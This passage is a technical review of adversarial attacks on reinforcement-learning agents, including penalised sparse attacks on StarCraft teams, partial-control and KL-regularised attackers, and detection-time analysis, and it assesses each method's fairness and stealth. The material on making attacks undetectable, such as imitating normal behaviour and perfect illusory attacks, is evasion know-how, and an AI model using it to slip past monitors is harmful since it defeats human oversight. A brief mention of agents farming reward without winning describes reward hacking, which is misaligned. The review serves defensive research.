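
Lin and colleagues, Sun, Zhang and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues all argue that an attacker is harder to detect when it acts less often. None of them tested this with a detector. Suppose a detector checks each frame separately and notices an altered one with probability $q$. If the attacker alters $k$ frames, the chance of noticing at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

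If each changed frame has a 5 per cent chance of being detected ($q = 0.05$), the chance of being caught at least once is about 23 per cent for five frames and almost 100 per cent for 250, so attacking fewer frames makes detection much less likely. But if each change is obvious, with $q = 0.9$, even a single attack has a 90 per cent chance of being caught.

The single-pixel attack may be closer to the second case. A changed pixel can take any brightness from black to white, although Qu and colleagues call their attacks practically imperceptible. The change can be up to 143 times what Lin and colleagues allow for each pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.007 moves the image $0.007 \times 84 \approx 0.59$ in Euclidean distance, while turning one black pixel white moves it by 1. A simple program can also easily find a white dot on a black background, although a person might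 miss it if it appears for only one frame.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues limit the number of attacked steps but not the size of each change. Fan and colleagues limit both, which makes more sense if the aim is to avoid detection. *Deep attack over the deep reinforcement learning* (2022) proposes a metric that scores an attack on both effectiveness and stealth.

The victim's behaviour may also reveal the attack. The threshold rule attacks when the victim is most confident and pushes it towards the action it ranks lowest. A defender could predict the next frame from earlier ones, as the critical point attack does, and compare the action the victim would take on that prediction with the one it actually takes. A sudden reversal would be suspicious even if the altered image looked normal. The check would have to be automatic, because the five attacks on HalfCheetah take only about 20 milliseconds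 in total, at about 4 milliseconds per step.

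## Penalising each attacked step in StarCraft team battles

Most of the Atari attackers that learned when to attack had a hard limit on the number of attacks. *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) replaces this limit with a penalty. The attacker can attack any number of times, but it loses $\lambda$ points of reward for each action it changes. The victim is a team instead of a single player, so an attack can be sparse both in how many members it affects and in how often it affects them.

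Hu and Zhang motivate the penalty with the examples of faulty machines and spies. The owner of a team of robots soon replaces one that fails constantly, but may keep one that fails now and then. A spy who sabotages every job gets caught, so a competent spy does it rarely. Earlier attacks on cooperative teams let the attacker act at every step.

### The team under attack

The victims fight in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on the victim's side, and a script controls the enemy. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same benchmark, describes its rules. Each unit sees only its surroundings, and at each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy in range. The whole team shares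 one reward, with points for damage, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The battle ends when all the units on one side are dead or time runs out.

Hu and Zhang trained most of their victims with QMIX, a method for teaching a team from a shared reward. Each unit has a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of each possible action from what that unit has observed so far. During training, another network, the mixer, combines the values of the units' chosen actions into one estimate for the team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The mixer takes the full state of the battle as an additional input, which the units' networks don't receive. QMIX adjusts all the networks together to bring $Q_{\text{tot}}$ closer to the reward the team just received plus the discounted value of its best joint action at the next step.

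The mixer's weights on the units' values are never negative, so for every unit

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

A higher value for one unit's action never lowers the team's value, so the best joint action is the one in which each unit takes its own highest-valued action. This avoids searching through about 1.5 billion combinations when eight units have 14 actions each. After training, the team no longer needs the mixer, because each unit can act on its own observations.

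### From a limit to a price

Let $M$ be the set of members under attack. At step $t$, the frozen policy of member $i$ would choose the action $b_{i,t}$, and the member actually takes $a_{i,t}$. The two can differ only for members of $M$. If the attacker may change at most $N$ actions in an episode, its problem is

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t \sum_{i \in M} \mathbb{1}[a_{i,t} \ne b_{i,t}] \le N$$

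where $R$ is the team's reward, $a_t$ contains every member's action, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Someone has to choose $N$ before solving this problem. Hu and Zhang wanted to know whether a small number of changes could ruin a team, so they would have had to try many values of $N$. They moved the count into the objective instead:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left( R(s_t, a_t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \mathbb{1}[a_{i,t} \ne b_{i,t}] \right)\right]$$

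Reversing the sign gives a reward for the attacker to maximise:

$$r_\alpha(s_t, a_t) = -R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \mathbb{1}[a_{i,t} \ne b_{i,t}]$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ for each unit whose action the attacker changes at each step, so changing two units' actions in one step adds $2\lambda$, the same as changing one unit's action in two steps.

With the rest of the team frozen, an attacker that controls one member faces a one-player problem. If $M$ has several members, they form a small cooperative team of attackers. Hu and Zhang use QMIX for both, because even a single attacker can learn from the full state of the battle through the mixer. Each step of training works as follows:

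1. The frozen networks compute the normal action $b_i$ of every member.
2. The attacker's networks choose an action for each member of $M$, occasionally at random in order to explore.
3. The simulator carries out these actions, along with the normal actions of all the other members.
4. The program reverses the sign of the team's reward and subtracts $\lambda$ for each changed action.
5. The program stores the result, and QMIX later updates the attacker from random batches of stored steps.

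The attacker has no separate option to leave a unit alone, so it can avoid the penalty only by choosing the same action as the frozen policy. It therefore has to learn the unit's normal behaviour as well as when to depart from it.

### A game where confidence misleads

Hu and Zhang use a small artificial game to show why the attacker should learn when to attack. The victim makes a fixed number of choices between two actions. Every sequence of choices leads to a different ending, and only the ending gives a reward. The victim plays perfectly, and its normal route passes through point A and later through point B. Changing its action at B sends it to point C, where its last choice is between rewards of 49 and −100.

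| Where the attacker strikes | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50 |
| A only | 48 |
| B only | 49 |
| B, then C | −100 |
| Anywhere else | 0 to 47 |

An attacker with at least two strikes should therefore choose B and C. The threshold rule from Atari strikes where the victim most strongly prefers one action over another. The two actions are worth 50 and 48 at A, and 50 and 49 at B. After conversion to probabilities, the gap between them is 0.76 at A and 0.46 at B, so any threshold low enough to allow a strike at B also causes one at A. The strike at A sends the victim down a branch that never reaches B. B has the smallest gap anywhere on the normal route, because a wrong turn at any point other than A or B leaves the victim with at most 47.

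The action values are a poor guide for the attacker because they are calculated as if the victim will play perfectly from then on. The value of 49 at B is for the best ending available after the wrong turn, but the attacker's choice should depend on the worst ending it can cause.

A second game, with three actions at each point, shows that an attacker must choose the right action as well as the right moment. At the first point to attack, the actions are worth 50, 49 and 48, and only the one worth 49 can lead to −100. An attacker that always forces the lowest-valued action picks the one worth 48, so it never reaches −100. Hu and Zhang designed both games to make the rules fail, so the games don't show how often the rules fail in practice.

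### When no penalty gives the right number of attacks

The first game also shows a limitation of the penalty. Striking at B and C lowers the victim's return by 150 points. After the penalty, the attacker's net reward is $150 - 2\lambda$, which is positive only if $\lambda$ is below 75.

A single strike lowers the return by at most 50, because the victim plays perfectly afterwards and never ends below 0, so after the penalty it is worth at most $50 - \lambda$. It is better than no strike only if $\lambda$ is below 50, and better than two strikes only if $\lambda$ is above 100, so no value of $\lambda$ makes one strike the best choice. As the penalty rises past 75, the attacker goes directly from two strikes to none, even though a hard limit of one strike would have a good solution.

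In general, let $D(n)$ be the most damage that $n$ strikes can do. A fixed penalty can select one strike only if

$$D(1) \ge \frac{D(0) + D(2)}{2}$$

Here the left side is at most 50 and the right side is 75. The same problem arises with larger budgets. Under a fixed penalty, the attacker never settles on a number of strikes whose damage lies below the straight line joining the damage from a smaller number and the damage from a larger one. At exactly $\lambda = 75$, the attacker could strike twice in some battles and not at all in others, but that would meet a limit of one strike only on average.

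Attacks in a battle could plausibly depend on each other. For example, one could pull a unit out of position and the next could stop it from returning. This barely weakens Hu and Zhang's argument, because any small number of changes that ruins the team supports their conclusion. It matters more to an engineer who wants to know the most damage that exactly three faults could do, and who would do better with a hard limit on the number of attacked steps.

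### Results

Hu and Zhang tested the attack in eight battles that QMIX normally wins. Each battle's name lists its units. Each side has three Marines in 3m, and one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots in 1c3s5z. In 3s_vs_4z, three Stalkers face four Zealots.

The most informative comparison is with a simpler attacker that also learns when to attack but always forces the unit's lowest-valued action. The table shows the team's win rate, the average number of changed actions and the average battle length in steps. Hu and Zhang report three versions of their own attacker for each setting, and the table uses the one with the middle win rate.

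| Battle | Members attacked | Win rate, no attack | Penalised attacker | Learned timing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 Marine | 97.2% | 0%, 4.3 in 23 | 0%, 4.0 in 40 |
| 8m | 1 Marine | 87.9% | 0.2%, 7.1 in 27 | 0.6%, 6.4 in 100 |
| 1c3s5z | The Colossus | 99.5% | 0%, 4.1 in 44 | 2.5%, 4.6 in 49 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 1 Stalker | 90.8% | 58.3%, 16 in 171 | 78.6%, 16 in 151 |
| 2s3z | 1 of 5 units | 97.5% | 0.5%, 11 in 120 | 22.1%, 33 in 88 |
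| so_many_baneling | 1 unit | 95.0% | 7.9%, 4.7 in 24 | 53.6%, 7.2 in 25 |
| 25m | 1 Marine | 98.4% | 69.3%, 30 in 47 | 70.7%, 42 in 62 |
| 25m | 5 Marines | 98.4% | 16.2%, 19 in 59 | 35.9%, 56 in 102 |

The two attackers are effectively tied in the small Marine battles, where forcing the lowest-valued action already does enough damage that learning a better action adds little. They also tie when they attack two Marines in 8m. In 3s_vs_4z, both attackers change 16 actions on average, but the penalised one does much more damage, which is the clearest evidence in the table that the choice of action matters.

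The threshold rule usually does worse than both. Against the Colossus, it changed 5.8 actions and still left the team with a 45.7 per cent win rate. In 3m, it needed 15.7 changes to reduce the team's win rate to 26.7 per cent.

The damage depends heavily on which unit the attacker controls. In 1c3s5z, changing four of the Colossus's actions makes the team lose the battle, but the team still wins 79 per cent of the time when the attacker changes 42 of a single Zealot's 61 actions. Hu and Zhang attribute this difference to the Colossus's larger role in the team.

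In 25m, the attack on a single Marine is sparse across team members but not over time, since the attacker changes about two-thirds of that Marine's actions. Much of the damage requires no skill, as random actions at 70 per cent of the steps reduce the team's win rate from 98.4 to 83.7 per cent, about half of the drop that the trained attacker achieves. With five Marines, nearly all of the damage depends on timing and choice of action, since random actions at a similar rate, 7 per cent of each Marine's steps, leave the team winning 96.5 per cent of its battles.

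The trained attacker is a better model of the spy, but these random results are more relevant to faulty machines, because ordinary faults aren't timed to do the most damage. In 3m, the team still won 85 per cent of its battles when one Marine acted randomly at a fifth of the steps.

Hu and Zhang found the same weakness in teams trained with two methods other than QMIX. These were VDN, which adds up the units' values, and QTRAN, which combines them in another way. Attacking five Marines from a VDN team in 25m reduced its win rate to about 1 per cent with 21 changed actions. Changing four of the Colossus's actions made a QTRAN team lose every time.

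### How fair was the test?

#### Choosing the penalty and the runs

Hu and Zhang trained attackers with several values of $\lambda$ but reported only the values that significantly lowered the win rate. They tested each attacker in 1,000 battles, so the standard error from testing is at most 1.6 percentage points, far too small to explain the large drops. The reported values range from 0.001 to 5, and without the unsuccessful ones, a reader can't tell how many values they would need to try for a new battle.

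Hu and Zhang also trained five attackers for each setting and discarded the two that left the team with the highest and lowest win rates. This makes training look more consistent than it was, and even the remaining three can differ considerably. Against another member of the 2s3z team, three attackers trained with the same $\lambda$ left the team with win rates of 1.5, 5.0 and 11.1 per cent. The results probably also understate how vulnerable the teams are, because a real adversary would use the most damaging attacker, which they discarded.

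Some attackers also did less damage than they could have. Hu and Zhang call their method the "optimal sparse attack", but only the exact solution to the penalised problem is optimal, and training may not find it. When they cut $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for one Stalker in 1c3s5z, the number of changed actions rose from about 14 to about 48, yet the win rate stayed near 84 per cent. Forcing the Stalker to take its lowest-valued action at every step reduced the win rate further, to 78.4 per cent.

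#### Comparing damage and sparsity together

The baselines did not make the same number of changes as the penalised attacker. Hu and Zhang reply that exact matching is unnecessary when one attacker makes fewer changes and also leaves the victim with a lower win rate. That is correct and covers most of the table, but it doesn't settle cases where one attacker does more damage and the other makes fewer changes.

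In an attack on one Stalker and one Zealot in 1c3s5z, the comparison between the penalised attacker and the learned-timing baseline depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalised attacker changed about 30 actions and cut the win rate to 48 per cent. The baseline cut it to 37 per cent but changed 163 actions, so neither is clearly better. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalised attacker changed 116 actions and cut the win rate to 29 per cent, doing more damage than the baseline with fewer changes. A fairer comparison would train every method at several levels of sparsity and plot damage against the number of changes.

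*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), a later study of teams whose members communicate, compared attacks at several attack rates and showed that the ranking of methods can depend on the rate. In its navigation task, some methods worked at moderate rates but lost their effect at higher ones, while others had a large effect only at high rates, so a test at a single rate could have favoured either group.

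#### Battles of different lengths

Hu and Zhang often describe sparsity as the percentage of steps attacked, but an attack can change how long the battle lasts. In 3m, the penalised attacker changes 18 per cent of the Marine's actions and the learned-timing baseline changes 10 per cent. The baseline looks much sparser, although both change about four actions. The number of changed actions is the safer measure, and the penalty is also based on it.

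Battle length may also indicate how the team fails. In the 2s3z row of the table, battles averaged between 119.5 and 119.7 steps under all three attackers. Averages that close together suggest that nearly every battle ran out of time. The attacked team may have survived without defeating the enemy, which the win rate doesn't distinguish from being destroyed.

The attacker's reward also measures something slightly different from winning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's creators, of how some teams learned to let enemy units regrow their shields so that they could earn points for damaging them again. If a team can collect reward without winning, an attacker that minimises the reward doesn't necessarily prevent the most wins.

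#### What the attacker needs to know

Hu and Zhang's algorithm takes every team member's value function as input, but uses it only to find that member's preferred action. An attacker that could run the team in a simulator and see what each unit would normally do would not need the value functions. The threshold rule and the learned-timing baseline do need them, because they depend on how strongly a unit prefers one action or which action it values least.

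The attacker still needs a lot of access. It receives the team's reward and the full state during training, and it overrides a unit's actions during the attack. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that overriding actions is a stronger assumption than falsifying observations. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) criticise most attacks on teams for assuming that the attacker can access the victims' weights or train substitutes for the victims. They study attackers that have only the agents' observations, or no access at all, and report effective attacks across 22 environments.

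### Later attacks with a fixed budget

In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues returned to a hard limit on the number of attacks. Their attacker sees how many attacks it has left, $k$, as Fan and colleagues' driving attacker does. At each step, it either waits or picks one unit to attack. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues prove that if a fixed rule determines the forced action, choosing both when to attack and which unit to attack is still an ordinary MDP. Their rule forces the unit to take its lowest-valued action, so Hu and Zhang's second game is also a counterexample to this method.

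To stop the attacker from using up its strikes too early, Yuan and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps its choices close to a reference policy that almost always waits. The best penalised policy satisfies

$$v(x \mid s, k) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s, k, x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $x$ is either "wait" or the unit to attack, and $Q$ is the value of that choice to the attacker, including later penalties. Suppose the reference waits 95 per cent of the time and attacks each of five units 1 per cent of the time. A strike on a given unit then becomes more likely than waiting only if its value exceeds the value of waiting by $\lambda \ln 95$, or about $4.6\lambda$. The penalty makes the attacker choosy, while the limit still holds in every episode.

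Lee and colleagues' 2025 Wolfpack attack is designed so that its strikes build on each other. It first attacks one randomly chosen unit, at a moment when a planning network predicts that the whole sequence will do a lot of damage. Over the next three steps, it attacks the units whose action values it calculates would shift most after the first strike, because they seem most likely to change their behaviour to help the first unit. It uses the team's value functions throughout and doesn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning.

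Lee and colleagues allowed every attack the same number of attacked steps in a given battle, either four or eight. Across six battles, a QMIX team's average win rate was 98.7 per cent without an attack, 78.6 per cent under random attacks, 69.6 per cent against attackers trained by Yuan and colleagues' method, and 39.4 per cent against Wolfpack.

These budgets equalise only the number of attacked steps. Yuan and colleagues' method changes one unit's action per step, while Wolfpack can change several. In 8m, Wolfpack attacks one Marine and then three Marines at each of the next three steps, so it changes up to 10 actions, compared with four for the other method. Hu and Zhang's penalty would be up to two and a half times as large for Wolfpack.

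The comparison is fairer in two of the battles, where Wolfpack attacks only one unit at a time. Wolfpack was more effective in 3m, where the team won 31.0 per cent of the time against it and 66.5 per cent against the other method. It was less effective in 3s_vs_3z, where the team won 84.4 per cent of the time against it and 72.4 per cent against the other method. Coordinating the attacks can clearly help, but some of Wolfpack's average advantage probably comes from changing more actions.

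A team that Lee and colleagues trained against the Wolfpack attack won 93.4 per cent of its battles under that attack, compared with 63.5 per cent for the best of the other defences they tested.

### Choosing which members to attack

Hu and Zhang fixed the attacked members before training. In 25m, for instance, they attacked Marines 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, one of 53,130 possible groups of five. They left open how to choose the group, and the contrast between the Colossus and the Zealot shows how much this choice can matter.

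*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker switch target units during the battle. At each attacked step, one network picks a unit and a second picks the action that unit should take. Both networks are trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the frozen team's reward as their own. After training, the attacker can't override actions, so it alters the chosen unit's observation instead. It computes this alteration using a substitute team trained to imitate the victims.

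Chen and colleagues tested this attack at several attack rates in eight environments, where it generally did more damage than four earlier methods. They also ran existing detectors on the attacks they compared, and theirs was the hardest to detect. However, their objective has no penalty per strike, so the attacker doesn't learn how many strikes are worthwhile.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose a fixed group of agents to attack in teams of up to 400. They prove that finding the most damaging group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even judging a single group properly requires training an attacker for it. They avoid this by using recordings of the team's normal behaviour to learn a value function that estimates the damage. In two environments where they also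 trained the attackers, its estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.97 and 0.91.

They then build up the group one member at a time. A greedy version always adds the member with the largest estimated damage, while another uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole sequence. At least one of the two beat all five alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks, though by very different margins. With 18 attacked members in a team of 144, the learned choice reduced the team's reward to 505, compared with 731 for a random choice. With 8 in a team of 64, the rewards were 282 and 298, a small difference given how much results varied between runs.

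In the main experiments, the attacker controls the selected members at every step, so the attack is sparse over members but not over steps. The same is true of the attack in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), where one hostile member learns to lead the others into a bad joint outcome. That attack worked in StarCraft and on real robot swarms.

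It is hard to tell, though, how much of the damage comes from misleading the other team members and how much from losing a useful teammate. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection and reports that making one member act randomly can alone increase failures severely. Any attack that takes over a whole member should therefore be compared with making that member act randomly.

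## Keeping the attacker close to normal behaviour

The StarCraft attacker received the same penalty for every action it changed. Swapping one ordinary move for another was penalised as heavily as making a soldier walk away from a fight, although an observer would probably notice only the second. Training can instead limit or penalise how far the attacker's behaviour departs from normal. This requires a *reference*, which is a policy or a set of recordings that defines normal behaviour.

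### An agent under partial control

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study an attacker that has hijacked another agent in the victim's environment, but not completely. At each step the agent obeys the attacker with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise follows its own normal policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + \kappa\,\pi_{\text{adv}}(a \mid s)$$

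With $\kappa = 1$ this is Gleave and colleagues' attack on simulated robots, and with $\kappa = 0$ there is no attack. The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker still faces a one-player problem, in which some of its chosen actions have no effect.

The budget $\kappa$ also limits how far the agent's behaviour can move. The *total variation distance* between two policies in a given state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Here it can never exceed $\kappa$. If the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that

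$$|V_{\text{ref}} - V| \le \frac{2\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \|d_{\text{ref}} - d\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ and $V$ are the victim's expected returns against the normal agent and the hijacked one, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ and $d$ describe how often each state occurs in the two cases. The factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appear because one changed action can alter all the states that follow.

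The bounds are very loose. The victim's return can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so with a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 the first bound is uninformative once the attacker controls 0.5 per cent of the steps, and the second once it controls about 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first bound may not be tight when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Their experiments use budgets of 20 per cent and above, so the proofs don't explain the results.

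The victim may see only what happens next, not the other agent's actions. In a third and more useful result, Liu and colleagues prove that, at any one step, what happens next changes no more than the agent's policy does, measured by either total variation or KL divergence. Limiting the change in the policy therefore also limits how much evidence the victim can gather from that step.

#### Experiments in RoboSumo

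The main tests use RoboSumo, in which two multi-legged robots wrestle. Liu and colleagues compared how an attacker with $\kappa = 0.2$ and an unconstrained attacker that won equally often affected the inputs to the victim's network that varied most. The constrained attacker changed the distribution of these inputs much less. In all three match-ups they tested, attackers with budgets of $\kappa = 0.3$ and $0.7$ also changed the distribution less than the unconstrained attacker did.

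This is limited support for the claim that a smaller budget makes the attack look more normal. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the ordinary policy still chooses about 80 per cent of the actions, so the robot could hardly look very strange. A smaller budget also generally reduces the win rate, so matching win rates probably meant picking an unconstrained attacker that was weaker than it could have been. Liu and colleagues measured distances between distributions and published animations, but they did not run a detector or ask people to spot the attacks.

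#### Training the victim against a faster attacker

The paper also contributes a defence. A victim and an attacker that learn at the same speed can cycle through strategies without settling. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the victim learns scissors to beat an attacker that plays paper, the attacker switches to rock, and the victim switches to paper. Liu and colleagues tried four standard training schemes in this game, and all four left the victim exploitable. The scheme that worked let the attacker find its best response before each small update to the victim.

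Computing a best response at every step takes too much computation for robots, so the attacker instead gets a much higher learning rate than the victim. The attacker then stays close to its best response while the victim slowly changes. With this method, the victim's average exploitability provably comes within any chosen $\delta$ of the lowest achievable value, after a number of steps that grows polynomially in $1/\delta$ and the size of the game. The proof assumes a separate probability for every action in every state, so it does not cover neural networks. It also sets the victim's learning rate in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's in proportion to $\delta^4$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the victim's learning rate would be 10,000 times smaller than the attacker's, ignoring constants.

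In RoboSumo, victims were trained this way for 30 million steps, and new attackers were then trained against the finished victims. The table shows the new attackers' scores.

| Budget the victim trained against | Attacker with $\kappa = 0.3$ | Attacker with $\kappa = 0.7$ | Attacker with $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
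| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If the score counts a tie as half a win, as the paper's victim scores do, an evenly matched opponent would get 0.5. Controlling 30 per cent of the steps therefore gives the attacker only a modest advantage over an undefended victim. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's budget should assume a large one. Training against an attacker with full control, rather than one with a budget of 0.3, lowers the victim's score by 0.06 when the real budget is 0.3, but raises it by 0.21 when the attacker has full control. The defence also beat self-play and training at a single speed.

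### A penalty for unusual actions

An attacker with limited control can still be detected. Suppose a normal wrestler never lies down. An attacker with 1 per cent control can lie down whenever it has control while the total variation distance stays below 0.01, but an observer who sees this once knows that something is wrong. A KL penalty rules this out because it is infinite if the attacker gives any probability to an action that the reference policy never takes.

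For a single decision, let $r(a)$ be the attacker's average reward for action $a$, $p(a)$ the reference probability and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The attacker maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Rearranging the definition gives $r(a) = \beta \ln\left(\pi^*(a)/p(a)\right) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

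$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r(a)/\beta}$. Over many steps, the action's value, which includes later rewards and penalties, replaces $r(a)$. Yuan and colleagues' budgeted StarCraft attacker has the same form.

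#### Rock-paper-scissors with a penalty

The earlier victim slightly favours rock, so paper earns 0.1 points a round on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. If the reference player chooses uniformly at random and $\beta = 0.1$, the three exponentials are $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^{-1}$, or about 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives an attacker that plays paper 67 per cent of the time, rock 24 per cent and scissors 9 per cent. It earns about 0.058 points a round, compared with 0.1 for always playing paper.

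In return, the regularised attacker is harder to detect. Suppose an observer knows both strategies and is trying to tell which one a player is using. The attacker plays paper about twice as often as the reference does, so each play of paper roughly doubles the odds that the player is the attacker. Rock and scissors lower those odds. When the player is the attacker, the log odds rise on average by the KL divergence, here 0.266 a round, so evidence of 100 to 1 takes about $\ln 100 / 0.266 \approx 17$ rounds. If the attacker always plays paper, the odds triple every round and the observer needs only about 4 rounds.

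| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of paper | Points a round | Rounds until 100 to 1 | Points won by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.058 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0067 | About 1,400 | 9.2 |

The last column shows that an attacker with enough time can do more total damage by cheating only slightly. When the penalty is large, the winnings per round fall in proportion to $1/\beta$, but the evidence per round falls faster, in proportion to $1/\beta^2$.

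To earn the same 0.058 points a round, a partly controlled attacker would need $\kappa \approx 0.58$, and the observer would catch it after about 15 rounds, compared with 17 for the KL-penalised attacker. The KL-penalised attacker lasts longer because it reduces its use of scissors, its worst move, more than its use of rock, while partial control reduces both by the same factor.

### Rewarding an attacker for imitation

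In *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper (2021) tried to train attackers that would pass for ordinary players in a simulated football game. Each agent controls a team of eleven, one player at a time, and chooses among 19 actions. The "insidious" attacker was rewarded for beating the victim and for acting like an independently trained, harmless player. Casper scaled each reward to mean zero and variance one, then weighted winning at 0.75 and imitation, measured by KL divergence, at 0.25.

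Casper gives two reasons for keeping an attacker close to normal behaviour. A car with a hostile policy would still have to drive sensibly when its victim wasn't around, and if the victim failed, its owner would find it harder to tell an attack from an accident.

After 15 million steps, the insidious attackers neither beat their victims nor imitated the harmless player well. Attackers trained without the imitation reward had beaten the same victims by 11.9 and 10.8 goals a game. Casper attributes the failure to the KL divergence, which becomes enormous when one policy almost never takes an action that the other takes. Some values exceeded $10^{25}$, and although Casper capped them at 10, they may still have distorted the combined reward. Casper proposes replacing KL with the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, which is twice the total variation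 distance and can't exceed 2.

A simpler cause of the poor imitation may be a sign error. The printed algorithm adds the KL divergence to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would reward the attacker for departing from normal behaviour. The error is probably only in the write-up, but it would explain the poor imitation if it were also in the code. Each experiment also had only two runs and used fairly weak victims, so the failure doesn't show that imitation penalties can't work.

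### Measuring stealth by detection time

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) starts from the detector instead of the attacker. The attacker replaces the victim's action after the victim has chosen it. The victim doesn't see the replacement, but it sees the next state and can test whether that state is a plausible result of the action it chose.

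For each state $s$ and intended action $b$, let $P(s, b)$ be the normal distribution of the next state and $P_{\text{att}}(s, b)$ the distribution under attack. The *information rate* is the average evidence per step,

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{att}}(s, b) \,\|\, P(s, b)\right)\right]$$

When $T$ is large, a victim that accepts one false alarm every $T$ steps on average needs at least about $\ln T / I$ steps to detect the attack. The standard CUSUM procedure achieves this bound. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. With one false alarm every 10,000 steps, an attack with a rate of $I = 0.56$ lasts about 16 steps before detection, and one with $I = 0.21$ lasts about 44.

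Russo and Proutiere point out that limiting how much each action can change does not guarantee that an attack will be hard to detect, because the limit ignores how the environment responds. A small change may have an obvious effect in a predictable system, while noise may hide the effect of a large one. If the environment is deterministic, any changed action that alters the next state can be detected immediately.

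The experiment used an inventory problem, where a manager keeps a warehouse stocked under uncertain demand. An attack with a limited information rate took about three times as long to detect as one with a limited change in action, although both reduced the manager's reward by a similar amount.

The best attack under this limit chooses its actions partly at random. Russo and Proutiere also trained a deterministic attacker with a fixed penalty on detectability. Its information rate stayed at about 0.56 until the penalty weight reached roughly 12, then dropped to zero. The StarCraft penalty can also make an attacker's behaviour change abruptly, because it assumes the observer knows which replacement action the attacker used, so mixing several actions does not reduce the penalty.

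Defenders can use the same mathematics. For a known system, a linear program finds the least detectable attack that pushes the victim's average reward below a chosen level, using a slightly cautious measure of detectability. Comparing how detectable this attack is across policies could help a developer choose a policy whose failures would be easy to notice.

### False readings that form a plausible story

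The sensor attacks described earlier limit the error in each reading, but the sequence of readings may still break the laws of motion. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit the whole sequence instead. If $\rho$ is the normal distribution over the sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences, and $\rho_{\text{att}}$ is the distribution under attack, their *illusory attack* minimises the victim's return subject to

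$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{att}}) \le d$$

An attack with $d = 0$ is a *perfect* illusory attack. No test on the victim's observations can detect it, however much data the victim collects.

Their simplest example has two starting states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees which state it is in and picks one of two actions, and its expected return without an attack is 1. An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but it also swaps the two frequencies, so about 20 episodes give the victim 100-to-1 evidence of an attack. The perfect attacker always lies in the first state and lies half the time in the second. The victim then sees the two states at their usual frequencies, and its expected return is 1/6.

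In a pole-balancing task, the perfect attack begins by reporting the mirror image of the robot's true starting position. The attacker then simulates what the victim's actions would do from that false start, and reports the simulated readings instead of the real ones. The victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. The attack requires no training, but it requires complete control of the readings, an accurate simulator and symmetrical starting positions. It doesn't limit how far the false readings can be from the true ones.

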